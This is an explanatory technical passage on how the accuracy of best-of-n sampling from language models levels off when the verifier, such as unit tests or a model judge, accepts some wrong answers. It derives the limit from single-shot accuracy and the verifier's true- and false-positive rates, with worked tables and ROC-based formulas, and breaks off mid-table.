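# How accurate best-of-n selection can become when the verifier accepts some wrong answers

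## Repeated sampling, verifiers and the two ways a verifier errs

Best-of-n selection is a way to get better answers from a trained language model without changing the model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question several times produces different answers, some right and some wrong. The system draws n answers, checks them automatically, and submits one. This uses extra computation when someone asks the question, so researchers classify it as test-time (or inference-time) scaling.

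The accuracy such a system can reach depends on its verifier. If the verifier never accepted a wrong answer, the system could keep sampling until it found a right one. Most verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers, and accuracy then usually levels off below 100%, however many samples the system draws. A few measurable rates determine that level, and they are easily confused with one another, including in the literature.

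### From many samples to one answer

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, split the procedure into two steps. The model first generates many independent candidate answers at a positive temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are. A verifier then picks the final answer. A verifier is anything that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate without access to the truth. For code, it is often a set of unit tests, which run the candidate on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. It may also be a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a network trained to score how good each answer looks. A majority vote is also a verifier, since it scores each answer by how many of the samples agree with it.

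Real systems often chain several checks. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system for programming contests that generated a very large number of programs per problem, ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, grouped them by behavior, and submitted at most ten. CodeMonkeys, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab for fixing reported software bugs, samples ten candidate edits, each paired with a test that the model also wrote. It keeps the three edits that pass the most tests, then chooses one of them in a separate selection step.

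The system can make its final choice by one of two basic rules. Under accept/reject selection, the verifier accepts or rejects each candidate, and the system submits either the first accepted candidate or a random accepted one. If the verifier accepts none, the system submits nothing. For a given n, taking the first or a random one is equally accurate, because the order of independent samples carries no information about which are right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, bases a proof on this equivalence and counts an empty submission as a failure. Under top-score selection, the system draws all n samples and submits the one with the highest score.

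Accept/reject selection can stop early and can decline to answer, while top-score selection has to wait for the last sample and always submits something, even when all n candidates are wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the same distinction between verification, which judges each candidate separately against a standard of correctness, and ranking, which compares candidates with each other. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses "Best-of-N" only for top-score selection and calls accept/reject selection "rejection sampling". A verifier that gives scores can be used for either kind of selection, since a threshold turns any score into a yes or a no.

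### The rates, on 100 candidate answers

Suppose a model produces 100 answers to one problem, 20 of them correct, and a verifier sorts them like this:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 18 | 8 | 26 |
| Verifier rejects | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

*Single-shot accuracy*, written p, is the probability that one sample from the model is correct, here 20 in 100, or 20%. On a single problem, it is also the base rate of correct samples. The *true-positive rate*, t, is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct answer, here 18 in 20, or 90%. The *false-positive rate*, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong answer, here 8 in 80, or 10%. The two correct answers it rejects are false negatives, and the eight wrong answers it accepts are false positives.

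The top row gives the *precision*. Of the 26 accepted answers, 18 are correct, so precision is 69%, and the remaining 31% is the *wrong share among accepted*. This share is much higher than the 10% false-positive rate because wrong answers outnumber right ones four to one, so a tenth of the wrong answers makes up almost a third of the accepted ones.

### Coverage and the accuracy of what the system submits

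*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of n samples is correct. Papers on code generation call it pass@n or pass@k. For one problem, if each sample is independently correct with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because (1 − p)ⁿ is the probability that all n samples are wrong. At p = 20%, coverage is 89% with ten samples and 99% with twenty.

After twenty samples, the pool almost certainly holds a correct answer, but only 69% of the answers accepted by the verifier in the table are correct, so the system still submits a wrong one in about three cases out of ten. The AlphaCode researchers used separate measures for the two quantities. Their n@k is the share of problems a system solves when it draws k samples and may submit only n of them for final marking. They describe pass@k, the special case where it may submit all k, as an upper bound.

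Brown and colleagues measured coverage by drawing 10,000 samples per problem on four benchmarks and up to 250 on a fifth, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real GitHub issues. For a problem with c correct answers among N recorded samples, they estimated coverage at a smaller n as 1 − C(N − c, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the chance that n samples picked at random from the N include at least one correct answer. They then averaged these estimates over problems.

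Coverage kept rising as n increased over four orders of magnitude. Among small models, Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming contests of CodeContests, and Pythia-160M's rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one sample and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. The logarithm of coverage often followed a power law in the number of samples, though not on every task. The Pythia models solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts.

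On the coding benchmarks, the same tests served as the verifier and defined a correct answer. The 56% is therefore coverage as measured by those tests, and any wrong patch that passed them counts as a success. Stroebl and colleagues make the general objection that a benchmark cannot reveal a verifier's false positives if it uses the same tests as the verifier.

Brown and colleagues' mathematics results do not have this problem, because the system had to choose an answer without seeing the answer key. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They tried three ways of choosing: a majority vote, the highest score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any method was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Iyengar later reanalysed the same released samples and found the same gap,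 with coverage at 98% and majority voting near 43%. A single sample from this model is right 27% of the time on average, so voting does help, but most of the gain comes from the early samples and then accuracy stops improving.

Bay and Yearick (2026) explain why in *When More Sampling Hurts*. As n grows, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often. When that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to choose it, even as coverage of the same problem goes to 100%. The accuracy of voting therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, they measured 87% for voting and 100% for coverage, again with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, voting reached 45% and coverage 88%, and voting had stopped improving by about 64 samples.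 More than half the samples were right on only 20% of those 500 problems. Much of the 45% came from problems where the correct answer won without a majority because the wrong samples were split among different answers.

Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers on GSM8K and judged more than 90% of it valid, including most of the reasoning on problems that the model seldom solved. This suggests that the rare correct answers in these pools are not just lucky guesses, and that a better verifier could have used the reasoning to recognise them. Sampling alone does not provide the information a verifier needs, though. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that a selector with no information about which of several possible situations it faces cannot have an edge in all of them, however many samples it sees. That information has to come from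 another source, such as running the code, checking a proof, or a reviewer that knows something about the task.

### What each kind of error costs

False positives in code are often ordinary bugs that the tests miss. In one exercise from HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, the task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues show a solution that also converts every number to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. It passes because the benchmark's original tests contain only integers.

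False negatives are also common. When Brown and colleagues ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, they found failures on 35 of 122 problems. Some of these problems allow several valid outputs but have tests that accept only one, and some test inputs break the problem's stated rules. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had flaky tests, which can pass a patch on one run and fail it on the next.

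Under accept/reject selection, rejecting correct answers increases the number of samples needed, while accepting wrong ones limits accuracy. With the model from the table (p = 20%) and a verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers and no wrong ones, the system needs 5.6 samples on average to reach its first acceptance. Halving the true-positive rate to 45% raises this to 11.1, but every submitted answer is still correct. The verifier in the table also accepts 10% of wrong answers. It reaches its first acceptance sooner, after 3.8 samples on average, but that answer is wrong 31% of the time. Drawing more samples does not fix this, because each new sample comes from the same mixture of right and wrong answers and is checked by the same verifier. Accuracy on the problem can approach but not exceed the verifier's precision, which depends on p, t and f.

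False negatives do little harm only when more samples are available. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, another set of GitHub issues, a language model judged patches written by a coding agent. With a single attempt per issue, submitting only the patches that the judge accepted cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a correct patch that the judge had rejected. No number of samples helps if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a problem. Stroebl and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt that it matters much in practice. The CodeContests tests come fairly close to it, since a correct program may still fail unless it happens to print the one output that the tests recognise.

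When f is above zero, rejecting correct answers also lowers accuracy. If the verifier in the table accepted only 9 of the 20 correct answers and still accepted 8 wrong ones, precision would drop from 69% to 53%. When f is zero, rejecting correct answers only increases the number of samples needed.

A sound proof checker has an f of zero. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so precision is 100% at any p. A checker may still miss valid proofs, for instance by running out of time, but more sampling makes up for that as long as the checker accepts some of the correct proofs the model can produce. Accuracy then rises with coverage. The guarantee covers only the formal statement, so if someone translates the problem into Lean incorrectly, a valid proof may not solve the original problem. Outside formal mathematics, verifiers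 with an f of exactly zero are rare.

### Two quantities called "false-positive rate"

Papers in this literature use "false-positive rate" in two ways, so anyone who takes numbers from them has to check which meaning applies. Some use it for the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, given that the answer is wrong, and others for the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the verifier accepted it. In the table above, the first is 10% and the second is 31%.

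Iyengar uses "false positive rate" to mean the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, given that the answer is wrong. Iyengar used HumanEval's original tests as the verifier and the much larger HumanEval+ test set as the truth, and found that this rate rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues used the same two test sets and reported that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates. This is part of their argument that a weak model may never match a strong one through repeated sampling. They don't formally define the rate in their main text, but they plot the accuracy of solutions that passed the tests, so their rate appears to be the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the verifier accepted it. Iyengar presents the rising rate as a replication of their result, although the rate they report falls as models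 become more capable.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a weak model gets 20 of 100 answers right, and the tests pass all of those plus 4 of the 80 wrong ones. Then f is 5%, and 4 of the 24 accepted answers, or 17%, are wrong. Suppose a strong model gets 90 right, and the tests pass all of those plus 3 of the 10 wrong ones. Then f is 30%, but only 3 of the 93 accepted answers, or about 3%, are wrong. Each of the strong model's mistakes is more likely to pass the tests, but it makes so few that an accepted answer is much more likely to be right.

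The AlphaCode researchers also used the term for the share of accepted programs that are wrong. They took 50 problems that one of their models had solved according to the tests and read one passing program for each. With the original CodeContests tests, 62% of these passing programs were wrong. After the researchers generated more tests and dropped problems that had too few, the figure was 4%. Neither figure is a value of f, and neither would apply to a model with a different single-shot accuracy.

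Some papers use other terms. In an appendix, Stroebl and colleagues call t "completeness" and 1 − f "soundness", so their soundness of 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval+ means an f of 25%. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) uses a "false acceptance rate" and, separately, a "falsely accepted" share, which is the proportion of all problems that end with a wrong accepted answer.

Confusing these two quantities can cause large errors. Someone who read the 31% in the table as a false-positive rate would expect the verifier to accept about 25 of the 80 wrong answers instead of 8, and would calculate precision as 42% instead of 69%. The false-positive rate, f, is a fraction of all wrong answers, while the wrong share among accepted is a fraction of all accepted answers. From here on, "false-positive rate" always means f, the probability that a wrong answer is accepted, and "wrong share among accepted"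 always means the probability that an accepted answer is wrong.

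## Calculating the accuracy limit for one problem

The model's single-shot accuracy p and the verifier's two rates, t and f, determine the accuracy limit of accept/reject selection on a single problem. Applying Bayes' rule once gives this limit. A little more algebra gives the accuracy after any finite number of samples, which shows how quickly a system approaches its limit.

### The limit and its odds form

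Take a single sample. The model produces a correct answer with probability p and the verifier then accepts it with probability t, so the sample is both correct and accepted with probability tp. By the same reasoning it is wrong and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The two together give the probability s that the verifier accepts a sample at all:

s = tp + f(1 − p)

The system submits only accepted answers, so the probability that a submitted answer is correct is the first part divided by the whole:

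accuracy limit = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

This is the verifier's precision. For the model and verifier in the earlier table (p = 20%, t = 90%, f = 10%), it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. Accuracy approaches this limit as n grows because the chance that the verifier rejects every sample shrinks towards zero. The system then almost always submits an answer, and 69% of the answers it submits are right. Dorner and colleagues derive the same expression for a fixed query, and Iyengar calls it the precision ceiling.

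The formula is easier to reason with in terms of odds, meaning the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A single-shot accuracy of 20% is odds of 0.25, or one to four. Dividing tp by f(1 − p) gives

odds that a submitted answer is correct = p/(1 − p) × t/f

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) makes this the central lemma of a theory of how to combine unreliable problem-solvers. The first factor is the model's odds of being correct before checking. The second, t/f, is the verifier's likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely it is to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. In the example the ratio is 9, so checking raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.25, which gives a probability of 2.25/3.25, again 69%.

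Because the ratio multiplies the odds, the same verifier can give very different limits on different problems. Stroebl and colleagues fitted a simple model to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval+, with t = 100% and f = 25%, so the ratio is 4. They divided the tasks into easy ones, where Llama's single-shot accuracy averaged 87%, and hard ones, where it averaged 13%. The limit is therefore 96% on a typical easy task and 37% on a typical hard one.

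Language-model judges can have much lower ratios. On answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Iyengar found that a judge picked at random from a group of eight accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.8. These rates are averages over many problems, but on a problem where they held exactly, a model with p = 20% could reach 31% accuracy, and one with p = 50% could reach 65%.

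Anyone who takes rates from these papers has to translate the symbols:

| Quantity | Dorner and colleagues | Iyengar | Aksu | Stroebl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-shot accuracy, p | π | p | p | r |
| True-positive rate, t | T | τ | β | c |
| False-positive rate, f | F | f | α | 1 − s |

In the last column s stands for soundness. Everywhere else here, as in Iyengar's paper, s is the probability of accepting a sample.

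### Why more samples leave the ratio unchanged

In the example, the verifier accepts about 18 correct answers and 8 wrong ones out of 100 samples, and about 180 and 80 out of 1,000. The rates t and f are the same for every candidate, so the proportion of correct answers among those accepted does not change.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that a majority vote over independent checks of the same answer can make a randomised verifier more reliable, provided that the verifier already tends to accept true answers and reject false ones. The theorem does not cover best-of-n selection, which draws different candidate answers and so counts as what the paper calls a search policy. Changing t/f requires changing the check, for instance by making it stricter. With a scored verifier, drawing more samples can itself make the check stricter, because the highest score in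 the pool keeps rising.

### Conditions for the formula

The main condition is that, for a given problem, each sample and its verdict are independent of the other samples and verdicts. *Give Up to Get More* notes that separate samples from one prompt at a fixed temperature satisfy this condition. Retries that include feedback from a failed attempt do not. A chain of self-correction or a tree search counts as one sample if each run starts afresh, and p is then the probability that a complete run ends in a correct answer.

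Iyengar warns that duplicated or near-duplicated answers may bias the calculation, especially at large n. Repeats that arise by chance don't cause this bias. If the model often produces the same wrong answer and the verifier always accepts it, f already reflects how often that happens. The bias arises when samples share something beyond the prompt, such as an opening passage of reasoning, so that one mistake affects several of them.

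The other condition is that t and f stay fixed on the problem. Both rates depend on the model as well as the verifier, because Dorner and colleagues define them over the answers that a particular model gives to a particular query. The HumanEval results for Vicuna-7B and GPT-4o showed that one model's rates are a poor guide to another's. If a system writes new tests for each problem, the formula needs the rates for those tests. Using rates averaged over many problems generally gives the wrong result, for reasons discussed with easy and hard problems.

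### Success after n samples

A system with a budget of n samples submits a correct answer at the k-th sample if the verifier has rejected the first k − 1 and the k-th is both correct and accepted. That has probability (1 − s)ᵏ⁻¹ × tp. Adding these probabilities from k = 1 to n gives a geometric series, with the sum

success after n samples = tp/s × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that draws all n samples and submits a random accepted one. The proof assigns each sample a random arrival time between 0 and 1 and has the system submit the first accepted sample to arrive, which is equivalent to choosing an accepted sample at random. For a sample that arrives at time u, each other sample has probability su of being accepted and arriving earlier. The sample arriving at time u is therefore correct and submitted with probability tp(1 − su)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging over u and multiplying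 by n gives the formula above.

The first factor, tp/s, is the accuracy limit. The second is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of the n samples. Only the second depends on n, so a submitted answer is equally likely to be correct whether n is 1 or 1,000. Increasing n only makes it less likely that no answer is submitted. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a single reasoning step that a system retries until a check accepts it or the attempts run out. The error rate among accepted results does not depend on the cap on attempts, and the total failure rate approaches that error rate as the cap rises.

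For the running example, s is 26% and the figures are as follows:

| Samples | Coverage | Submits something | Submits a correct answer | Submits a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 2 | 36% | 45% | 31% | 14% |
| 5 | 67% | 78% | 54% | 24% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 66% | 29% |
| 20 | 99% | 99.8% | 69% | 31% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 69% | 31% |

With one sample, the system does slightly worse than the unaided model, because it has no other sample to use if the verifier rejects a correct answer. Going from ten samples to twenty raises coverage by ten percentage points but success by only three.

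The chance of success on a single problem never falls as n grows. An extra sample matters only if the verifier has rejected all the earlier ones, and it then has probability tp of being correct and accepted. The gain from sample n + 1 is therefore tp(1 − s)ⁿ, which cannot be negative. After n samples, the gap to the limit is the limit times (1 − s)ⁿ, so each sample closes a fraction s of the remaining gap, which is 26% here. Ten samples bring the system to 95% of its limit, and sixteen bring it to 99%.

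Iyengar also gives a bound on this distance that does not require p. Since s is a weighted average of t and f, it is at least as large as the smaller of the two, so the distance shrinks by at least that fraction with each sample. The bound can greatly underestimate how fast the distance shrinks. In the example, it guarantees a reduction of only 10% per sample.

The system's chance of success equals tp times the average number of samples it draws. Aksu shows that a system that stops at its first acceptance or after n samples draws (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)/s samples on average. With a cap of ten, the system in the example draws 3.66 samples on average, so its chance of success is 3.66 × 0.18, or 66%. Each draw has the same 18% chance of ending the search with a correct answer. Lowering f doesn't change that chance, but it raises success because fewer wrong answers end the search early and the system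 draws more samples on average.

Some systems submit a random candidate when the verifier has accepted none. Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) analyse this rule in *T1* for a model that is right half the time. For a general p, the rule adds (1 − s)ⁿ × p(1 − t)/(1 − s) to the success rate. This is the chance that every sample fails the check multiplied by the share of correct answers among rejected ones. With one sample, the success rate is p, because the system submits its only candidate regardless. With ten samples, the rule adds about a tenth of a percentage point in the example, and it does not change the limit.

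### Small budgets hide the false positives

If the verifier had the same t but accepted no wrong answers, the probability of success after n samples would be 1 − (1 − tp)ⁿ. Iyengar proves that the real probability is at most nf lower. In the proof, both verifiers check the same samples. They lead to different submissions only if the real one accepts a wrong answer, and the chance of that is at most nf(1 − p), which is no more than nf. With f = 0.1% and twenty samples, false positives therefore lower the success probability by at most two percentage points.

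The bound is too loose to be very useful at larger values of f. For f = 10% and five samples, it allows a gap of 50 points, while the true gap is 9 (63% against 54%). With one sample there is no gap, since a wrong answer fails whether or not the verifier accepts it. With two samples the gap is only 1.4 points, because accuracy suffers only when the verifier accepts one correct answer and one wrong one and the system then picks the wrong one. With ten samples the gap is 20 points.

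A trial with very few samples is therefore a poor guide to where accuracy will level off. Suppose a second verifier also accepts 90% of correct answers but accepts only 1% of wrong answers instead of 10%. After two samples, accuracy is 33% with the second verifier and 31% with the first, but the limits are 96% and 69%, respectively.

### How the limit responds to p, t and f

With t held at 90%, the limit for different models and false-positive rates is:

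| Single-shot accuracy | f = 50% | f = 10% | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 5% | 9% | 32% | 49% | 83% | 98% |
| 20% | 31% | 69% | 82% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 64% | 90% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 88% | 97% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

In the running example, halving f from 10% to 5% raises the limit from 69% to 82%. Increasing t from 90% to 100%, so that the verifier never rejects a correct answer, raises it only to 71%. The second gain is smaller because, in the odds form, halving f doubles the odds, while raising t from 90% to its maximum of 100% multiplies them by only 1.11.

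Raising t can still matter. If a verifier accepts only 45% of correct answers, doubling t raises the limit as much as halving f does, and it also speeds up the search. Once t is near 100%, it has almost no room to rise, so further improvement in the limit has to come from lowering f, which can be halved again and again.

A better model also raises the limit. Doubling p from 20% to 40% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7, from 0.25 to 0.67, because the share of wrong answers falls as the share of correct ones rises. If t and f stayed the same, which they may not, the limit would rise from 69% to 86%.

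### The false-positive rate that a target requires

Someone who needs a particular accuracy can turn the formula round. For a target accuracy A, the largest false-positive rate that still allows it is

f = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − A)/A

With p = 20% and t = 90%, a limit of 90% requires f to be at most 2.5%, a limit of 95% requires about 1.2%, and a limit of 99% requires 0.23%. The verifier in the example has f = 10%, so it would have to accept about one-eighth as many wrong answers to make 95% possible. Reaching 95% means raising the odds of a correct answer from 1:4 to 19:1, which requires a ratio t/f of 76, and the example verifier's ratio is 9.

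The same equation can be solved for p instead. If the verifier can't be improved, a limit of 95% requires a model with a single-shot accuracy of about 68% on the problem, again assuming that t and f are the same for the new model.

A system that meets the requirement exactly has an accuracy limit of 95%, so it falls short of that target with any finite budget. At f = 1.2% and ten samples, success is 83%, and the verifier accepts none of the samples in 12% of cases. A stricter verifier also needs more samples to reach its first acceptance, averaging 5.3 at f = 1.2% compared with 3.8 at f = 10%. Anyone with a fixed budget should therefore apply the target to the finite-n formula as well as to the limit.

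### When correct answers are rare

A false-positive rate of 1% has little effect on the limit if the model is right half the time, but a large effect if the model is rarely right. Suppose p is 1% and the verifier accepts every correct answer. In 100 samples, it accepts the one correct answer expected on average and about one of the 99 wrong ones, so the limit is about 50%. When p is small and t is close to 100%, the limit is roughly p/(p + f), which depends on the size of f relative to p. For the limit to reach 95% at p = 1%, the verifier could accept no more than about one in 1,900 wrong answers.

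*Give Up to Get More* includes an experiment in this range, using four sets of hard problems on which the models' single-shot accuracy averaged between 1% and 9%, with a budget of 16 attempts per problem. One method used a related model's past results to direct attempts towards problems that looked solvable. On the hardest sets, with an error-free verifier, it solved up to 14 percentage points more of the problems than a method that worked through the unsolved ones in turn. This advantage hardly shrank, and sometimes grew, when the verifier wrongly rejected 20% of correct answers. It fell by about 40% when the verifier accepted 2% of wrong answers, and almost disappeared at 5%.

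The experiment measures the benefit of steering attempts rather than the accuracy limit, but the same arithmetic applies. On a problem that the model never solves, a verifier with f = 5% has a 56% chance of accepting at least one wrong answer in 16 attempts. If it does, the system treats the problem as solved and moves on.

### Extreme values of the rates

If p is zero, the limit is zero, and each extra sample only makes a wrong submission more likely. With f = 10%, the system submits a wrong answer 65% of the time after ten samples and 88% of the time after twenty. An acceptance looks the same whether or not the model can solve the problem.

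If f is zero and tp is not, the limit is 100%, as with a sound proof checker, but reaching it can take many samples. With p = 1% and t = 50%, the first acceptance takes 200 samples on average. If p and f are both zero, the verifier accepts nothing and the formula for the limit becomes zero divided by zero, which Iyengar sets to zero.

When t equals f, the verdict gives no information about correctness, so the limit is p, the model's accuracy without a verifier. With a small sample budget, accuracy is below p because the verifier sometimes rejects every sample, leaving the system with nothing to submit. For example, if the verifier accepts each answer with probability 50%, a model with p = 20% has a success rate of 10% with one sample and 17.5% with three.

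When t is lower than f, the limit falls below p. Aksu points out that such a verifier is still informative, since reversing its verdicts gives a ratio of (1 − t)/(1 − f), which is above one. With p = 20%, t = 30% and f = 60%, the limit is 11%, and reversing the verdicts would raise it to 30%. However, it is difficult to know when to reverse them. A verifier that accepts whatever matches the model's most common answer behaves like this on problems where that answer is wrong. Reversing its verdicts would help on those problems but reduce accuracy on problems where the common answer is right.

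## Calculating the limit when the verifier gives a score

The formulas so far treat t and f as fixed, but when a verifier gives a score, such as 7 out of 10, both rates depend on the lowest score that counts as acceptance, so each threshold has its own accuracy limit. Top-score selection uses no threshold and needs a separate formula. As a system becomes more selective under either rule, only the highest scores continue to affect its accuracy, which then depends on how much more often correct answers receive those scores than wrong answers do.

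### The ROC curve for one problem

For one problem and one model, the ROC curve plots t against f as the threshold varies. At the highest thresholds the verifier accepts almost nothing, so t and f are both close to zero. At the lowest threshold it accepts everything, so both are 100%. Dorner and colleagues write the curve as a function, t(f), the highest true-positive rate that any threshold achieves while keeping the false-positive rate at or below f. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the curve is a diagonal line, because every threshold accepts equal shares of the correct and the wrong answers.

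The slope of the curve at a point is the likelihood ratio for answers that score exactly at the threshold. If lowering the threshold slightly lets in another 5% of the correct answers and another 1% of the wrong ones, the slope there is 5. The ratio t/f, which covers all the accepted answers, is the slope of the straight line from the origin to that point.

Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, or AUC. This equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A verifier with an AUC of 50% does no better than chance.

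Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given problem, the accuracy of both selection rules depends only on p and the ROC curve. Two verifiers with the same curve therefore give the same accuracy, even if they work differently.

### Raising the threshold

With no cap on the number of samples, accept/reject selection at a given threshold draws 1/s samples on average and has accuracy tp/s. Raising the threshold reduces both s and t, so it requires more samples on average and improves accuracy only if s shrinks by a larger factor than t.

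Close to the origin, the curve is nearly a straight line, so t ≈ λf, where λ is its slope there. Substituting this into the precision formula makes f cancel:

accuracy limit = λp / (λp + 1 − p)

Expressed as odds, the limit is p/(1 − p) × λ. This is the formula for a yes-or-no verifier with t/f replaced by λ, the likelihood ratio of the highest-scoring answers. It holds when the curve starts at the origin and is smooth near it.

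### The formula for top-score selection

Dorner and colleagues give the accuracy of top-score selection as an integral over the whole curve. For n of at least 2,

accuracy with n samples = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫₀¹ (1 − s(f))ⁿ⁻¹ df

where s(f) = p × t(f) + (1 − p)f is the probability that a sample scores above the threshold whose false-positive rate is f.

The formula counts the ways a wrong answer can be selected. Any of the n samples could be selected, and each is wrong with probability 1 − p. A wrong answer is selected if the other n − 1 samples all score lower. If a fraction f of wrong answers would score higher than this one, each of the other samples scores lower with probability 1 − s(f). A random wrong answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of wrong answers, so f is uniform between 0 and 1, and the integral averages over it. With a perfect verifier, t(f) is 1 everywhere and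 the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is coverage.

When n is large, (1 − s(f))ⁿ⁻¹ is close to zero except where s(f) is around 1/n or smaller, so only the part of the curve near the origin matters. There, s(f) ≈ (λp + 1 − p)f. The integral is about 1/(n(λp + 1 − p)), so the probability of submitting a wrong answer approaches (1 − p)/(λp + 1 − p), which is one minus the accept/reject limit. The two rules reach the same limit because the highest-scoring answer in a very large pool has a score that few samples reach, just like an answer that passes a very strict threshold.

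Training a model against the verifier may run into the same limit. A common reinforcement learning method rewards answers that the verifier accepts and penalises the model for departing from its original behaviour. Dorner and colleagues prove that as this penalty shrinks to zero, the ideal trained model produces the same distribution of answers as accept/reject selection at the same threshold. The theorem concerns the best possible outcome for a single prompt, so it does not cover what the model learns on one problem and applies to another.

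### An example with three score levels

Real scores often take only a few values. Iyengar gives a version of the top-score formula for this case, with ties broken at random. If R(b) is the share of all samples that score at level b or below, the top-scoring of n samples lies at level b with probability R(b)ⁿ − R(b − 1)ⁿ. The accuracy is the sum, over all levels, of this probability times the level's precision. As n grows, the selected sample is almost certain to come from the highest level that any samples reach, so the limit is the precision of that level.

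Suppose that p is 20% and that two verifiers sort answers as follows:

| Score | Verifier A: correct answers | Verifier A: wrong answers | Verifier B: correct answers | Verifier B: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Middle | 50% | 29% | 88% | 3% |
| Low | 30% | 70% | 10% | 95% |

At verifier A's high level, the likelihood ratio is 20. That raises the odds of a correct answer from 0.25 to 5, so the limit is 83%. At verifier B's high level, the ratio is 1, so the limit is 20%, the same as with no verifier. Yet B separates correct from wrong answers much better overall, with an AUC of 92% compared with 73% for A. Improving B at its lower levels would not change its limit.

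The binned formula gives the accuracy of top-score selection at each n:

| Samples | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 27% | 33% |
| 5 | 40% | 57% |
| 10 | 51% | 68% |
| 20 | 63% | 65% |
| 50 | 79% | 45% |
| 100 | 83% | 29% |
| No limit | 83% | 20% |

Verifier B might be a judge that gives its highest scores to some unusual kind of wrong answer. Such answers seldom appear in a pool of five or ten, but a pool of 100 almost always contains one, and best-of-n selects it.

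Accept/reject selection can avoid this problem by using a lower threshold. If the system accepts middle and high scores from verifier B, t is 90% and f is 5%, so 82% of the submitted answers are correct after an average of 4.5 samples. Accepting only high scores raises the average to 50 samples and lowers accuracy to 20%. The two rules therefore share the same limit when the accept/reject threshold keeps rising. If the threshold is fixed, the accuracy of accept/reject selection stays at that threshold's precision.

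Iyengar measured top-score selection on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, using combined scores from Weaver, a method that pools many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, accuracy was between 86% and 93% with 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected the answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, top-score selection reached about 43%, while a single judge call per answer gave 46% to 49%. Both the verifier and the selection rule differ in these comparisons, so it is unclear which caused the difference. The results do show that a score that works very well on one set of problems can be a poor choice on another.

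### When there is no plateau below 100%

Accuracy can approach 100% if some correct answers outscore every wrong answer that the model can produce. The ROC curve then starts at a true-positive rate t(0) above zero. Each sample has probability p × t(0) of being one of these correct answers, so top-score selection fails with probability at most (1 − p × t(0))ⁿ. With p = 20% and t(0) = 5%, 300 samples bring the failure rate below 5%. Accept/reject selection with the threshold set just above the highest-scoring wrong answer is always right, and needs 100 samples on average.

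A sound proof checker meets this condition whenever the model can produce a proof that the checker accepts. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible example from causal reasoning. Its checker examines answers about whether the average effect of a treatment exceeds some value. It tests whether the answer adjusts for suitable variables, given a graph of what causes what, and then recomputes the effect from the data. The paper defines a strict certificate and proves that no wrong answer can earn it if the supplied graph and data distribution are correct and every combination of the variables has a positive probability. However, the selection method ranks answers by how many of six checks they pass, and the certificate requires more than passing all six, so the proof does not cover every answer with the highest score.

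There is also no plateau if the likelihood ratio keeps growing without bound as scores rise, even though wrong answers can reach any score. Suppose that scores follow normal distributions with a variance of one, centred on 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The likelihood ratio at score y is e^(y − 0.5). With p = 20%, the precision at each score is:

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Precision at that score |
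|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 | 53% |
| 3 | 12 | 75% |
| 4 | 33 | 89% |
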